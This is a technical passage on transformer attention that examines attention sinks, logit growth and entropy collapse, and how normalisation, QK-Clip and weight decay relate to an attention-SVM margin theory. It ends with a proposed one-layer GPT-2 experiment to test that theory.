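Language models show a more extreme kind of sparsity. Much of their attention often goes to an attention sink, a token that carries little information. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that the first token receives the most attention in 98% of heads in Llama and other widely used language models. Sinks also occur at separator tokens in BERT and at background patches in vision transformers.

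This can be consistent with a theory in which attention selects the best token, because a token that carries no information can still have the highest score. Suppose two informative tokens have scores of −0.5 and −0.2 because they would push the prediction the wrong way, while a third token has a value vector of zero. Because of the residual connection, selecting the third token leaves the prediction unchanged. Its score of 0 is the highest, so it is the optimal token.

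This is essentially the "no-op" account of sinks. Attention probabilities must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to add must still place its attention where it has little effect. In support, Su and colleagues cite studies of BERT, vision transformers and language models in which sink tokens had unusually small value vectors.

Sinks also have a function in other accounts. A sink could serve as a constant bias, because its contribution to the output is nearly the same for every query. Sinks could also limit how much tokens mix over many layers, which would keep the tokens' representations distinct.

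Varre and colleagues offer an explanation of attention sinks that doesn't assume they are useful. In their value-softmax model, training concentrates attention even when the task doesn't require it. If every position has the same target and the same token starts ahead at each position, all positions end up attending to that token.

They tested this idea with two-layer transformers on an induction task, in which random tokens precede a pair that the model can predict from the context. They counted a head as a sink head if it gave the first token more than 90% of its attention at the random positions, where there is nothing to retrieve. They compared softmax with sigmoid, linear and three other attention functions, each with and without normalisation. Functions with positive, normalised weights consistently produced more sink heads than functions that lacked normalisation or allowed negative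 weights. In their example heads, a clear sink appears with softmax but not with unnormalised sigmoid or linear attention.

Varre and colleagues also compared two 7-billion-parameter language models, one with softmax attention and one with unnormalised sigmoid attention, matched in hyperparameters and computing budget. On random text samples, heads in the softmax model gave a significantly larger share of their attention to the top token than heads in the sigmoid model.

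These comparisons show that normalisation matters, but they do not distinguish between the two explanations, because removing normalisation both ends the competition between tokens that drives the value-softmax dynamics and removes the need to put unused attention somewhere.

Gated attention is a better test because it keeps the softmax. It multiplies a head's output by trainable factors between 0 and 1, so the output can be reduced to near zero without a sink. In one study that Su and colleagues describe, gating reduced the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. This favours the no-op account, since the sink shrank even though the softmax and trainable values remained. It does not rule out a general tendency towards low entropy, because gated heads could still concentrate on other tokens. Checking this would require measuring the entropy of the attention as well as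 the first token's share.

Adding 1 to the softmax denominator reduced attention on the first token from 65% to 3.3%. This result is harder to interpret because the change is algebraically the same as adding an invisible token with a logit of 0 and a value vector of zero. The attention may simply have moved to that token. Similarly, a trainable key bias can move the sink from the first token to the bias.

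The value-softmax model does not easily explain the small value vectors of sinks. With the logistic loss, the selected column's projection onto the target grows without bound in the model, whereas a real sink contributes little to the output. Both explanations could still be partly right if training amplifies a small early preference for a harmless token. Su and colleagues describe the training dynamics of sinks, including how the value vectors shrink, as largely unexplored.

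### Logit growth and entropy collapse in large runs

In large models, growing logits can disrupt training. The entropy −Σ s_t log s_t, a common measure of how concentrated attention is, ranges from log T for uniform attention to zero when one token receives all the attention. In 2023 Shuangfei Zhai and colleagues found that entropy often falls sharply in unstable runs, a problem called entropy collapse. *MERIT* (2025) cites other work that found almost one-hot attention in models with nearly 8 billion parameters, and training failures once the largest logit exceeded about 10,000.

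*QUEST* (2026) describes a feedback loop that can drive this growth. If attending to a token reduces the loss, training can lengthen both its key and the queries that match it. The longer key and queries then increase each other's gradients.

The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025), on a language model with about a trillion parameters, describes an earlier trial of Muon on a model with 53 billion parameters. The largest attention logit passed 1,000 within 15,000 steps. Only a few heads had such large logits, and the problem occurred less often with AdamW.

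This growth is much faster than the theorem about ordinary gradient descent predicts. After 15,000 steps, a logit gap that grows like log t would be only about 10 plus a constant that depends on the step size and the data. Muon's steps usually stay about the same size when the gradient shrinks, so its weights can grow much faster, as they do under normalised gradient descent.

Weights outside attention also grow. *Musec* (2026) reports that in a small GPT model trained with Muon at a high learning rate, spectral norms reached 300 to 400 in the MLPs as well as in the query, key and value matrices. An MLP does not select tokens, so a token-selection margin cannot explain why its weights grow.

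The largest logit is also an imperfect measure, because the theory concerns the gaps between logits.

Concentrated attention is sometimes harmful. *TQL* (2026) links a collapse in attention entropy to worse performance in transformers trained to estimate the value of actions in reinforcement learning. The theory allows this, since gradient descent can select the wrong token. But if the theory is consistent with both helpful and harmful concentration, observing concentration is weak evidence for it.

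*NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) reports a more suggestive pattern in a transformer for tabular data. In one run, trainable factors that scale the attention logits kept growing in one layer while the loss hardly changed. The SVM theory predicts this growth near saturation, where increasing the weight norm barely reduces the loss further. But attributing the growth to a margin would require knowing the logit gaps and the direction of the weights.

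In *MUON-RT* (2026), fine-tuning a language model changed its largest logit by at most 1% and the norms of its query and key weights by less than 0.05%. The heads with the largest logits were sink heads. Such small changes in logits and weights provide almost no evidence about a limit at infinity, and W mostly keeps the direction it had after pre-training.

### How normalisation, clipping and weight decay change the limit

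Developers often limit the logits deliberately, for example with query-key normalisation, which rescales every query and key to a fixed length before taking their dot product. With 128 dimensions per head and vectors of length √128, no logit can exceed about 11.3 after the usual division by √128. If one key matches the query perfectly and 10,000 others are orthogonal to it, the matching token receives about 89% of the attention. Doubling the weight matrix K or Q doesn't change the logits, so a theorem about weight growth no longer implies that attention sharpens.

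Many versions of query-key normalisation multiply the normalised vectors by trainable gains, which can grow in place of the weights. This happened in the run from *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular*, so its developers removed the gains and applied weight decay to the one remaining scale per head. In *QK-Normed MLA* (2026), the gains caused only slow growth, and the largest logit levelled off. But in a driving model described in *DriveZero* (2026), the largest logit reached 5,125 even with query-key normalisation.

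It also matters which vectors are normalised together. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) found that, with Muon, normalising all the heads of a layer jointly let a few heads develop very large logits. Normalising each head separately stopped the growth.

Other methods do not modify the queries or keys. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) lists several, including soft-capping, which passes the logits through a bounded function. The dot products can still grow before the cap is applied (*Kimi K2* report), so the model's weights could go to infinity while the attention probabilities approach a mixture spread over several tokens.

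Kimi K2's developers used QK-Clip, which rescales the weights directly. After each training step, it compares the largest logit S in each head with a threshold τ = 100. If S exceeds τ, it multiplies the head's query and key weights by √(τ/S). With S = 400, for example, this halves both sets of weights and reduces the logits to a quarter. In an ordinary attention head, this reduces the norm of W without changing its direction.

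A cap of 100 is loose by the standards of the theory, because a logit gap of 100 leaves a competing token with less than 10⁻⁴³ of the attention, far more saturation than matters in practice. In the Kimi K2 run, the largest logit quickly reached the cap, then declined to a stable range after about 30% of the training steps. Clipping does nothing below the cap, so it alone does not explain the decline. Weight decay, which the optimiser also applied, is one possible cause.

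There is causal evidence that the large logits themselves can make training fail. In *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026), clipping the query and key weights partway through low-precision training rescued both test runs, which finished with losses of 3.67 and 3.70. Making a numerical adjustment inside the softmax at the same step instead left the final losses at 6.45 and 8.07.

Weight decay changes the direction of the solution as well as its length. Take the earlier example of two sequences whose attention SVM solution lies at 26.6°. Under gradient flow on the summed linear loss with decay of strength λ, p converges to the point where

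σ(p₁)(1 − σ(p₁)) = λp₁ and 2σ(2p₂)(1 − σ(2p₂)) = λp₂.

| Decay λ | Final p | Angle | Attention on the two best tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (3.33, 2.24) | 33.9° | 96.5% and 98.9% |
| 0.001 | (5.24, 3.21) | 31.5° | 99.5% and 99.8% |
| 10⁻⁶ | (11.4, 6.33) | 29.1° | More than 99.99% each |
| 0 | Infinite length | 26.6° | Tends to 100% each |

In every row, attention selects the right tokens, but even very weak weight decay permanently leaves the direction 2.5° from the SVM solution. A real model could therefore select tokens as the theory predicts without ever converging to the predicted direction. For a model trained with weight decay, the fair comparison is with the best solution under the same penalty.

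### Has anyone measured the direction?

No published work appears to compare the key-query matrix of a trained language model with an attention SVM solution. The BERT experiments described earlier measured training speed, and the comparison of Muon with AdamW measured singular values, which do not show whether a matrix separates the selected tokens from the rest by the widest margin.

The position paper *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) suggests a related test, which is to wait until a network makes no training errors, then track the margin of its final classifier and its alignment with an SVM. But that SVM separates examples, not tokens, and language models rarely reach zero training error on ordinary text because the next word is often uncertain.

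The closest measurement comes from *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026), which used synthetic data and a fixed first layer and generally found cosines of 0.8 to 0.95 with the SVM solution. These are far above the cosine between two random high-dimensional matrices, but that baseline is too easy, because any update that favours the selected tokens is likely to resemble the SVM solution to some extent. In the two-sequence example, the first gradient from the origin points along (1, 2) and the SVM solution along (2, 1), so their cosine is already 0.8.

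### An experiment in one layer

GPT-2 would be a convenient model for a direct test because it adds position information to the token vectors and does not normalise queries and keys. Many newer models instead rotate queries and keys according to their positions, so no single matrix W gives all the logits. GPT-2's query and key biases can be included in W by appending a constant 1 to every token vector.

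1. Choose a head that attends to different tokens in different contexts, such as an induction head. A sink head would be too easy, because a matrix of rank one can often favour the same token for every query.
2. Record the layer's inputs for several thousand sequences, with one query from each, and keep those in which one token has at least 99% of the head's attention. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 dimensions. With fewer sequences than that, and no more than 769 tokens in each, almost any choice of tokens would be separable, so finding an SVM solution would mean little.
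3. Give each token all of the head's attention in turn and record the loss. This shows whether the selected token is locally optimal.
4. Freeze everything else and train W alone from its current value, using gradient descent without weight decay or clipping. Normalised steps would keep saturation from stalling the run.
5. Track the cosine between W and the SVM solution Ŵ, along with the smallest logit gap divided by ‖W‖_F, which can be at most 1/‖Ŵ‖_F.

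The cosine between W and Ŵ should be compared with the cosines between Ŵ and two kinds of baseline, the first gradient from W = 0 and other matrices that separate the same tokens by a smaller margin. If W ends up no closer to Ŵ than these baselines are, its alignment with Ŵ is not evidence of margin maximisation.

The same measurements on the original GPT-2 weights would test ordinary training, in which K and Q are separate matrices and all layers train at once. This comparison should include the nuclear-norm solution and a solution with weight decay. If W approaches Ŵ when trained alone but the original weights do not match any of these solutions, the one-layer result holds in a real network, but joint training or the optimiser determines the direction in practice. If W does not approach Ŵ even when trained alone, the third step would help to explain why. The selected tokens may not be locally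 optimal, or a mixture of tokens may give a lower loss than any single token.
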